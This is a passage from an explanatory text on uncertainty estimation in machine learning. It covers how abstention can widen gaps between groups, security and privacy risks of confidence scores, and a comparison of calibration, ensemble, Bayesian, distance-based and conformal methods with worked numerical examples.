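These accounts conflict with the official lists less than they seem to. The official lists contain things people want from a system, and hardly anyone wants an uncertainty estimate for its own sake. A hospital wants to miss fewer diseases and to know when it may have missed one, and an uncertainty estimate can help with both. Because uncertainty estimation is a tool that serves several aims, it fits more naturally in a list of methods than in a list of goals.

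In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues name fairness, privacy and security as core parts of the field but do not cover them. These are the aims that uncertainty estimates can damage.

Levene and Wooldridge suggest that uncertainty estimates can also apply to the trustworthiness properties themselves. Suppose a hospital checks whether the eye-scan model works for patients with a rare inherited disorder and finds that it is right for 10 out of 12. The accuracy is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. With only 12 such patients, the hospital does not yet know whether the model treats them fairly, and it should report that uncertainty.

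*Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) identifies four steps where trust in an analysis can break down: turning a real-world goal into a question about the available data, turning that question into mathematics, choosing an algorithm, and writing the code. A model's uncertainty estimate is usually calculated as if most of these choices were correct, so it doesn't account for errors in them.

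One of their examples is an analysis that combined seven trials of microcredit (small loans in developing countries). All seven teams measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption. Even a very narrow interval around the average effect on profits would not show whether families live better. The average could be positive even if a few borrowers gained a lot and others lost.

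Their other, more encouraging example is the forecast of the 2020 US presidential election that Gelman helped build for *The Economist*. After it went live, the team noticed that some of the predicted ranges looked implausible. They found flaws in their assumptions about how the states' results move together, rebuilt the model, and explained the changes publicly. If they had published only the most likely winner, the mistake would have been much harder to spot.

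### Transparency

Users need to know how uncertain a prediction is, which the prediction alone doesn't show. Levene and Wooldridge describe a practitioner who should diagnose a disease only if a model's estimate, based on a lab test, is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7.0 and the estimate is 7.3. If the uncertainty interval is 7.1 to 7.5, the diagnosis is positive. If the interval is 6.8 to 7.8, it contains the threshold, and the practitioner can say "I am uncertain" and ask for a second opinion. Levene and Wooldridge call the diagnosis definite whenever the threshold is outside the interval. That word is slightly too strong, because even a well-made 95% interval misses the true value in one case out of 20.

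People affected by a decision also have an interest in this information. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, says that tools for predicting whether someone will commit another crime should report confidence estimates. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 5* contrasts a simple tool that gives a "35% chance of recidivism" with one that reports that the person's chance is 80% likely to be between 20% and 50%. Developers can get such a range by bootstrapping, in which they train on many resampled versions of the dataset and see how much the predictions vary. The range is more useful to a defence lawyer than the single figure.

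Partnership on AI points out that such error bars are relative to the training data, so the range can miss distortions in that data. If the police arrest people in one district more often than elsewhere for the same conduct, every resampled dataset contains the same distortion. With plenty of distorted data, the range could be both narrow and wrong.

The value of disclosing uncertainty also depends on how people use it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) cites studies in which people struggled to interpret uncertainty information and sometimes made worse decisions with it. The paper also stresses that a warning describes the model's state and does not show whether the prediction is right. A single uncertainty score also does not show whether the doubt comes from a blurred scan or an unfamiliar camera.

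### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention applies the same confidence threshold to everyone, but it may not benefit everyone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets with known shortcuts, meaning features that usually accompany the right answer without causing it. In chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung also have a chest tube, because a tube is the usual treatment.

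Jones and colleagues split each dataset into groups by the combination of correct answer and shortcut. One group, for example, consisted of patients who had fluid but no tube or other support device. The models were ordinary ones that did not use the group labels. The researchers raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured accuracy among the remaining answers in each group.

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. For the group that had the lowest accuracy to begin with, the results were much less good:

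- **Hair colour in photographs of faces:** accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- **Birds, chest X-rays and toxic online comments:** accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- **Logical relations between sentences:** accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all cases. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

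To see how much of this came from the way the models abstained, Jones and colleagues compared each model with an artificial baseline. At each threshold, the baseline had the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real model, but these were drawn at random from all the model's right and wrong answers, ignoring groups. The worst-off groups did substantially worse under the real model than under the baseline, so the models' confidence favoured groups that were already doing well. Results were similar with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

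The X-ray shortcut suggests why. If a model has learned to treat a chest tube as a sign of fluid, it answers "no fluid" with high confidence for a patient who has fluid but no tube. Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence answers, including some correct ones, and keeps the confident mistakes. Patients with fluid but no tube also most need a correct answer, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

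Jones and colleagues make this precise with a quantity called the margin. For two possible answers, they define confidence as

c = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score of the chosen answer. This gives c = 0 when p is 0.5 and c = 1 when p is about 0.88. The margin M is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains whenever M is between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is

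accuracy(τ) = P(M ≥ τ) / [P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)]

Abstention therefore removes the middle of the margin distribution, and accuracy on the remaining cases depends on the relative sizes of the two tails. The table applies the formula to three invented groups whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is τ = 1, so the model answers only when its score is at least 88%.

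| Group | Average margin | Accuracy if the model always answers | Accuracy with abstention | Answered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| B | 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| C | −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

Group B gains from abstention, but less than group A, so the gap between them grows from 24 points to 27. Group C loses, because more of its confident answers are wrong than right. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric margin distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that they thin out quickly enough on the left, as the bell curve does. For these distributions, abstaining more always helps a group whose accuracy started above 50% and always hurts one that started below.

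The groups also differ in the last column, where the model refers two thirds of group B to a person but less than half of group A. Conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of answers, can be similarly unequal, because its sets can contain the correct answer at the target rate on average but less often for some groups.

### Remedies, and what later work found

If unequal accuracy at the start causes the problem, developers can try to reduce the inequality in training. Jones and colleagues used a form of distributionally robust optimisation that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. The groups then started with similar accuracy, and abstention improved accuracy for all of them. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and developers often don't know this.

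Another approach considers fairness when choosing where to abstain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) compares such a method with abstention based on uncertainty alone. Uncertainty-based abstention gave slightly better predictions, especially when predicting income, but its false negative rate (the share of actual positives that a model misses) differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women.

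Another problem, raised in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), is that most existing methods check fairness only for broad groups. A model tends to have low confidence on small subgroups because it has seen few examples of them, and a check on "women" or "patients over 70" can miss this. The paper proposes settling predictions for a small subgroup by consistency with the broader groups it belongs to, rather than abstaining. This would spare its members extra referrals, but it assumes that they resemble the broader groups, which may be unknown for patients with a rare disorder.

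Abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* reports that Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a model that must answer every case cannot always satisfy criteria such as equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Letting the model decline some cases can make it possible to meet the criterion, provided that developers consider the groups when choosing those cases.

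Even if accuracy were equal, abstention itself would still be a burden. Sargeant and colleagues analyse this burden under UK law, using hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. In the credit example, when the model abstains, a loan officer decides without seeing its prediction. The applicant may wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer handles the case. If uncertainty is concentrated in one group because the model had less data about it, two equally creditworthy people can go through different procedures.

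Sometimes a model's scores overstate the uncertainty. Suppose the lender withholds predictions with an entropy of 0.9 bits or more, which means any score between about 32% and 68%. A model can be well calibrated across all applicants but poorly calibrated for people with short credit histories. If it pulls their scores towards 50%, an applicant in this group with a 75% chance of repaying might get 65% and go to manual review because of an error that developers could have corrected.

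Sargeant and colleagues argue that a formally neutral threshold can therefore lead to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They prefer an approach they call selective friction, in which the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Because nobody loses access to the prediction, they consider this easier to defend in law, though still risky. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions, which would depend on how officers react to the flag. Their systems are hypothetical, so the analysis does not show how often the problem occurs.

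### Security: who controls the confidence score?

Nearly all uses of uncertainty estimates rest on the assumption that nobody has tampered with them. Sargeant and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their yellow flags. It can fail in at least two ways.

An outsider may attack the model through its inputs. Sicking and colleagues note that certain small changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. An attacker can use this to change a diagnosis, and may also be able to raise the confidence score, because it comes from the same output. The false diagnosis then passes the threshold meant to stop it. An attacker could also lower the model's confidence on thousands of ordinary scans, which would overwhelm the specialists with referrals. A confidence score that works well on ordinary inputs may therefore give no protection against an attacker, so developers need to test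 it under attack as well.

An organisation may also have a reason to misreport its model's uncertainty. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", citing work by Rabanser and colleagues from the same year. An institution that would rather not serve certain people can have its model defer on them and present this as caution. For example, a lender could train its model to report 55% confidence for everyone from a poor district, even though the model predicts their repayments correctly 95% of the time. Instead of being refused, the applicants would wait for a manual review, perhaps until they gave up.

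A calibration check could expose this lender, because answers with 55% confidence should not be right 95% of the time. But the auditor has to check the district separately. If 2% of applicants live there, the gap of 0.40 adds only 0.008 to the overall calibration error, which is too little to notice. Evidence may also be scarce, because a lender sees repayments only from people who got a loan. The more applicants it puts off, the fewer outcomes there are to check.

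### Privacy

Confidence scores can reveal whose data a model was trained on. A model often fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so it tends to be more confident about them. Someone who already has a patient's scan could submit it to the eye-scan model and treat an unusually high score as a hint that the scan was in the training data. If all the training scans came from a clinic for one disease, the score would also hint at the patient's diagnosis. Rounding or hiding the scores makes this harder, but it also removes information that doctors need.

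Private training methods limit how much any single record can influence the model, usually by adding random noise during training. The model still learns a pattern that appears in 1,000 patients but may miss one that appears in three. NIST warns that when data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy, which can affect decisions about fairness.

Private training also makes uncertainty estimates less reliable for rare cases. To recognise a rare case as unfamiliar, a method needs fairly precise information about which cases the training data covered, and private training deliberately blurs that information. So the patients who most need a reliable warning may get the least reliable one. The conflict is probably only partial, because a model that memorises less is also less prone to overconfidence on new scans. But a developer who adds private training should measure calibration again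 afterwards, separately for small groups.

### A system that is safe but not trustworthy

Suppose an eye-scan service refers a patient to a specialist whenever its confidence is below 99.9%, and the specialist examines the patient within two days. In tests, the service misses almost no disease. However, it refers 60% of patients from one ethnic minority and 10% of everyone else, so patients from the minority lose far more working days to appointments. The company also refuses to publish the service's error rates, and outsiders can tell from its confidence scores who was in the training set.

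If safety means low risk of severe harm and low uncertainty about it, the service is safe, because a lost working day is unwanted but not severe. It is not trustworthy under either official list, because it falls short on fairness, transparency and privacy. Both lists include safety, so an unsafe system cannot be trustworthy under either.

The example depends on where society sets the threshold for harm. Someone could argue that unequal delays, repeated over many thousands of patients, are a severe harm to the minority as a whole. The service would then be unsafe too, and much of the difference between the two terms would disappear.

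This is one reason many authors use the terms interchangeably. Another is that in critical systems, the main reason not to rely on a model is that it may hurt someone, so making the model safe and giving people good reason to rely on it are largely the same work. Sicking and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they write "trustworthy (safe)", because they describe the field as tackling the weaknesses that keep neural networks out of safety-critical applications. Yet one of their examples is a factory model that inspects the surfaces of mass-produced goods and passes doubtful items to a person. The manufacturer needs to be able to rely on this model even if a scratched surface never hurts anyone.

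| | Safe machine learning | Trustworthy machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent severe harm | Make reliance on a model justified |
| Failures addressed | Dangerous errors, unfamiliar conditions, wrong objectives | The same failures, plus unfair treatment, secrecy, leaks of personal data and lack of accountability |
| Evidence accepted | Failure rates under stated conditions, tests under unfamiliar conditions, arguments that the remaining risk is tolerable | The same evidence, plus error rates for each group, privacy tests, documentation, audits and self-assessments |
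| Role of uncertainty estimation | Triggers a fallback when an answer may be wrong, and shows developers where the model lacks data | The same role, plus telling users and affected people how far to rely on an answer; can work against fairness and privacy |

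## How is uncertainty estimated, and what does each method guarantee?

Developers have four main ways to make the eye-scan model flag doubtful answers. They can rescale the model's scores, train several models and compare them, average over many plausible versions of one model, or measure how far a new scan is from the training data. Each method gives an uncertainty estimate for every prediction, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right unless strong assumptions hold. Conformal prediction can be used on top of any of these methods and has a proven guarantee, but that guarantee applies to sets of answers and holds only on average over many patients.

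### Rescaling the scores

The cheapest method, temperature scaling, corrects the scores of an existing model. Before the softmax step, a network has a raw number zₖ for each answer k, which researchers call a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An ordinary model has T = 1. To find a better value, developers pick the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled scans they did not use for training. If a scan has a logit of 4 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", its disease score is 98.2% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 2.

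This works because cross-entropy is lowest on average when the scores match the true frequencies, and fitting a single number, unlike training a large network, can't lower it by memorising the labels. Changing T never changes which answer has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With only two possible answers, it also preserves the ranking of patients by score, and therefore the AUROC.

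Temperature scaling guarantees only that T is roughly the best single correction for scans like the held-out ones, not that the model is calibrated. If the model is overconfident about older patients and underconfident about younger ones, no single T can fix both. Temperature scaling also ignores whether an input is familiar. If a photograph of a hand has logits of 6 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers its disease score only from 99.8% to 95.3%. Gillis and Trappenberg describe calibration as correcting the scale of confidence, which leaves other methods to make confidence reflect gaps in what the model has learned. They add that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that prompted this research, so the correction may be small.

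### Training several models

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks with the same design and training data but different random initial weights. Its prediction is the average of the members' scores, p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ. The members tend to agree on inputs where the training examples determine the answer, but they can extrapolate differently where there are no examples, so their disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

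The calculation is simplest when the prediction is a number, such as eye pressure. Each member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², which describes the noise it expects around that mean:

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of an ensemble's members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If three members predict pressures of 18, 20 and 22, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4, the epistemic part is 2.7 and the total is 6.7.

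An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as one network, and most developers use about five. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard in practice because they have repeatedly outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in independent tests. The usual explanation is that networks with different starting values settle on quite different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Versions that need less computation tend to lose this variety. In BatchEnsemble, for example, all members share one large table of weights and differ only in a small set of multipliers, so the members end up nearly identical.

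An ensemble offers no general guarantee, because members trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. For example, all five networks in one ensemble may learn to rely on the black border that a hospital's camera leaves on its images, and then agree on a wrong prediction.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, proving that disagreement between ensemble members can depend on how they are trained and not on what the data leave open. In one setting, training drives all members to the same predictor, so disagreement falls to zero even though real uncertainty remains. In another, the members fit their training data exactly, and the variance between them is proportional to the square of α, the scale of their random starting values. Doubling α therefore quadruples the reported variance without any change in the data. The estimate might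 still rank inputs sensibly, since α² multiplies every input's variance equally, but its absolute size would mean very little.

### Averaging over plausible models

Bayesian methods start from a prior p(w), a distribution over the network's weights w that describes which values are plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). The prediction then averages over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

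p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose only two settings of the weights were possible. One has a posterior probability of 90% and gives a scan a disease score of 20%, and the other has a probability of 10% and gives the same scan a score of 90%. The prediction is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%, and the gap between 20% and 90% reflects the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

A network with millions of weights makes this integral impossible to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it in several ways:

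- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** wanders through possible weights, spending more time where the posterior is high. It approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough, but it is extremely expensive for large networks.
- **Variational inference** fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually a separate bell curve for each weight. This doubles the number of values to learn.
- **The Laplace approximation** takes a trained network and puts a bell curve around its weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises nearby. Developers often apply it only to the last layer, which is cheap but treats everything the earlier layers have learned as certain.
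- **Monte Carlo dropout**, with its repeated runs of a partly switched-off network, is also a form of variational inference, as Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016. It needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but each prediction takes many runs.

Except for long Markov chains, these methods usually explore only the neighbourhood of one solution, so they tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. With dropout, the estimated uncertainty also depends on how many units the developer chooses to switch off.

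Bayesian methods guarantee predictions that are calibrated on average over the problems the prior describes, provided that the prior and the noise model correctly describe how the data arose and the computation is exact. None of these conditions holds for a large network. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, point out that a posterior can then be narrow around a wrong answer. For example, if a Bayesian fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data will make them more certain about the best straight line, but the error from assuming a line will remain.

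### Measuring distance from the training data

Other methods use a single network and check whether a new input resembles the training examples. They compare features, the list of numbers f(x) that the network's later layers compute from an input x, rather than raw pixels, because shifting an image slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values.

In one version, each answer k has a centre eₖ in feature space, and its score depends on the distance from that centre:

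scoreₖ = exp(−‖f(x) − eₖ‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, a scan at distance 1 from the "healthy" centre scores 0.61, and a scan at distance 4 scores 0.0003. The scores don't have to sum to 1, so a photograph of a hand can score close to zero for both "healthy" and "diseased". Other versions estimate the density of training examples in each part of feature space, or replace the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

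All of this fails if the network discards the information that makes an input unusual. A network trained only to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones has no reason to keep features that distinguish eyes from hands, so it may place a hand right next to the healthy eyes. Spectral normalisation tries to prevent this by limiting how much a layer can stretch distances. Many networks have layers of the form x + g(x). If g changes distances by a factor of at most c, where c is less than 1, then for any two inputs x and x′

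‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖

Different inputs therefore can't map to the same point, but this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. At c = 0.5, four layers preserve at least 1/16 of the original distance, and ten preserve at least about 1/1,000. The guarantee also bounds distance, not error, so an unfamiliar scan may be easy to diagnose and a familiar-looking one hard.

Evidential networks also need only one run. They output an amount of evidence for each answer, so 1 unit for "healthy" and 1 for "diseased" means the network has little evidence either way, while 500 and 500 means a well-established 50% chance. But each training scan has a single label, which doesn't show how much evidence the network should output. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss doesn't push the network towards the right amount.

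### How the methods compare

| Method | Main target | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Total uncertainty on familiar data | A held-out set; almost nothing per prediction | Accuracy unchanged; calibration usually better on similar data |
| Deep ensemble | Both kinds | M times the training and M runs per prediction | None in general |
| Bayesian methods, including dropout | Both kinds | From one extra calculation to many times normal training, often with many runs per prediction | Calibrated on average if the prior and noise model are right and the computation is exact |
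| Distance-based methods | Mainly epistemic | About one run per prediction | With spectral normalisation, different inputs stay some distance apart |

The best method depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many of them on ImageNet using the same type of network. A single ordinary model was hard to beat at abstaining on likely mistakes, but ensembles and some other methods were clearly better at detecting images very different from ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures. The single model probably did well at abstaining because many mistakes on familiar images involve two similar-looking classes, and ordinary scores already reflect this doubt. Evidential networks did badly at both tasks.

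These tests measure whether an estimate is useful, not whether it is correct. To measure correctness, Wizgall and colleagues built problems with known answers. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated new outputs from random functions with known noise, so they could compute which functions were still plausible after seeing the training data. The epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, under their definition, is the expected extra error compared with knowing the true function. For squared error it has two parts:

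epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible true values + (prediction − their average)²

If the plausible values average 20 with a variance of 1, and the model predicts 23, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (23 − 20)² = 10. An ensemble whose members all predict about 23 would give an estimate near zero.

Wizgall and colleagues ran 17 methods on 312 tasks, ten times each, and measured how well each method ranked the inputs by uncertainty. The correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods used Gaussian processes, one with spectral normalisation, and an evidential network was among the two worst. Every method tracked the variance better than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they all tended to miss the part that comes from bias. The tasks were small problems with numerical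 outputs, and the methods may rank differently on images.

A follow-up test by Wizgall and colleagues shows why it is risky to judge epistemic estimates by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained the methods on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. The two best methods reached an AUROC of about 0.98. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the same two methods fell to about 0.54, close to guessing, and a deep ensemble came first with 0.67.

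### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

For predictions that are categories, such as "diseased", researchers usually measure total uncertainty with the entropy of the averaged scores, H(p̄). This has an exact split into two parts. Let pₘₖ be member m's score for answer k, and p̄ₖ the average over the members. Then

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ p̄ₖ

because p̄ₖ is the average of the pₘₖ. Next, write log₂ p̄ₖ as log₂ pₘₖ − log₂(pₘₖ/p̄ₖ):

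H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ [−Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ pₘₖ] + (1/M) Σₘ [Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ/p̄ₖ)]

The left-hand bracket is the entropy of member m. The right-hand bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far member m's scores are from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are equal. So

total entropy = average member entropy + disagreement

The usual reading is that average member entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Here are two ensembles with two members each and the same mean prediction of 50%:

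| Members' disease scores | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the second row, each member's entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. Ideally, an ensemble's results would resemble the first row for the blurred scan and the second row for the scan from the unfamiliar camera. The same formula works for dropout runs and samples from a Bayesian posterior.

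### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on attaching a correct probability to each answer. It returns a set of answers, and it guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Suppose the eye-scan model grades diabetic eye disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage), and the clinic accepts an error rate of 10%. The procedure is as follows:

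1. Set aside 99 patients whose true grade is known and whose scans the developers did not use for training.
2. For each of them, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the model's score for the true grade. A high s means that the model did badly on that patient.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, q.
4. For a new patient, calculate 1 − p for every grade, and return all grades for which it is at most q.

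If q is 0.85, the set includes every grade with a score of at least 15%. A clear scan with 93% for "none" gets the set {none}. A doubtful scan with 20% for "none", 40% for "mild", 35% for "moderate" and 5% for the rest combined gets {none, mild, moderate}.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every order in which the 99 calibration patients and the new patient could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from the same group of patients satisfy it. The proof is short:

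- Calculate s for the new patient too, using the true grade, which nobody at the clinic knows yet. There are now 100 values.
- By exchangeability, the new patient's value is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. If there are no ties, each rank has a probability of 1/100.
- If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration values are below it, so it is no greater than q, the 90th smallest calibration value.
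- The true grade is then in the set, because the set includes every grade whose value is at most q.
- The probability of this is 90/100, so coverage is 90%.

Ties can raise coverage but cannot lower it, because a value equal to the cut-off is still included, so coverage is at least 90% with or without ties. With n calibration patients and an error target of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The 1 added to n counts the new patient.

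The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. If its scores were random, the sets would still contain the true grade at least 90% of the time, but most would be too large to be useful. Developers should therefore report the size of the sets along with their coverage. Sets can also be too small. If the model is usually right, q may be as low as 0.3, and a scan with no score of 70% or more gets an empty set, which the clinic would have to treat as a referral.

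For numerical predictions, developers can train a model to predict a low and a high value, measure how far outside this range the true values fall in the calibration set, and widen the range by the cut-off. The same proof applies. All these methods require little extra apart from the labelled patients, whom the developers can't use for training. But if the clinic buys a new camera, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new patients aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

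### The guarantee is an average

Suppose coverage is 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, whose photographs are dark or cloudy. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee is met, even though the sets for patients with dark or cloudy photographs omit the true grade 55% of the time.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A clinic has only one, and its 99 patients may be unusually easy to predict. If patients are independent and there are no ties, the coverage a clinic gets varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

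If developers can identify the neglected group in advance, they can calibrate it separately, and the proof holds within that group. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration patients per group. With eight, k is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight values. The set must then include all five grades for the guarantee to hold, and this is likely for patients with a very rare disorder.

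No method can extend this guarantee to every individual patient without further assumptions. Suppose a method used data from 10,000 people to guarantee 90% coverage for each patient, whatever the population. For any scan, we can define a group of similar scans so narrow that only one person in a billion has a scan in it. The chance that the data include even one such person is at most 1 in 100,000, so the data would look practically the same whether these people had no disease or severe disease.

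Suppose a method guarantees that, among patients with any given scan, its set of possible grades includes the true grade at least 90% of the time. If all the patients with one particular scan had severe disease, the method would have to include "severe" in their sets at least 90% of the time. Since the data would look the same if those patients were healthy, it must include "severe" almost as often in that case too. The same argument applies to the other four grades, so each grade must be in the set about 90% of the time, however clear the scan looks. A clinic could achieve that without a model by giving 90% of patients, chosen at random, a set of all five grades and the rest an empty set.

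The argument relies on the possibility that a tiny group of patients differs completely from other patients with nearly identical scans. Developers can rule this out by assuming that similar scans have similar chances of disease. This assumption about eyes and cameras is often reasonable, but the conformal proof does not justify it.

### Can anyone separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

The entropy split is mathematically exact, but researchers disagree about whether its two parts should be called "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and whether any alternative works better.

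Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that disagreement measures conflict and not ignorance. Suppose a model has no information about a scan and treats every chance of disease from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. We would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible, but the formula gives only 0.28 bits, with another 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. If the model has enough information to rule out everything except 0% and 100%, and treats those two as equally plausible, the formula gives the maximum of 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though the model is less ignorant.

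They also object to adding the two parts together, because the aleatoric part is only an estimate and depends on the model's limited knowledge. They trained image classifiers on increasing shares of the available data, from 1% to 100%. The images didn't become any less noisy, so the aleatoric estimate shouldn't have fallen, but it did in three cases out of four. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on irregular polygons. A Laplace approximation put nearly all of the added uncertainty in the epistemic part, while an ensemble put some in each, so the split depended on the method as well as the input.

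Another of their results is less convincing. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but estimated epistemic uncertainty usually stayed very low, although they expected it to rise somewhat. A nine-pixel image often doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so most of the uncertainty caused by shrinking is probably aleatoric.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the problem lies in the concepts themselves. It shows that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. These can differ, and the average entropy of ensemble members' predictions may be a poor estimate of any of them. The paper proposes starting from the decision to be made and defining uncertainty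 as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is how much new data would be expected to lower that loss.

Defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action can change which patients count as uncertain. Suppose a clinic assigns a loss of 100 to a missed disease and 1 to a needless referral. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, referral is best and has an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 0.5% chance, not referring is best and also has an expected loss of 0.5. The two patients are therefore equally uncertain under this definition, even though their entropies are 1 bit and 0.05 bits.

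Young argues against defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Suppose a faulty new camera tints all diseased eyes red and all healthy eyes green, or the reverse, and nobody knows which. Every labelled scan comes from the old camera. For a scan from the new one, the entropy split gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty. One labelled scan from the new camera would remove this uncertainty, but no number of additional scans from the old camera would reduce it.

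Young accepts that the definition still works if "more data" includes data from the new camera, but only if people specify which data they mean, and in practice they often don't. A hospital that sees high epistemic uncertainty and labels more of its usual scans may be wasting its money. Even including a small share of scans from the new camera may not be enough. If each labelled scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from that camera, there is a 37% chance that a set of 10,000 contains none.

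*JUCAL* (2026) notes that additional measurements, such as a blood test, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. The paper proposes a way to calibrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together.

The remaining empirical question is whether the estimates from existing methods behave differently from each other. In a 2024 benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether inputs with high aleatoric estimates also had high epistemic ones, and reported that the two were heavily entangled. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes similar problems for models that outline objects in images. It adds that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow, so that the total measures little besides the aleatoric part.

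Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, now think the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 results suggested. Estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty should be somewhat correlated, because noise makes it harder to learn the underlying pattern. For example, if a clinic estimates a patient's eye pressure from ten readings, doubling the variance of the readings also doubles the variance of their average. In their artificial problems, the true noise and the true variance of the plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42. A deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so they were not too entangled by this standard. The correlation was 0.57 for an evidential network and 1.00 for one method based on decision trees, whose two estimates ranked the inputs identically. When Wizgall and colleagues used their fuller definition of epistemic uncertainty, which includes the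 model's bias, every method they reported was too entangled, though the ensemble only slightly.

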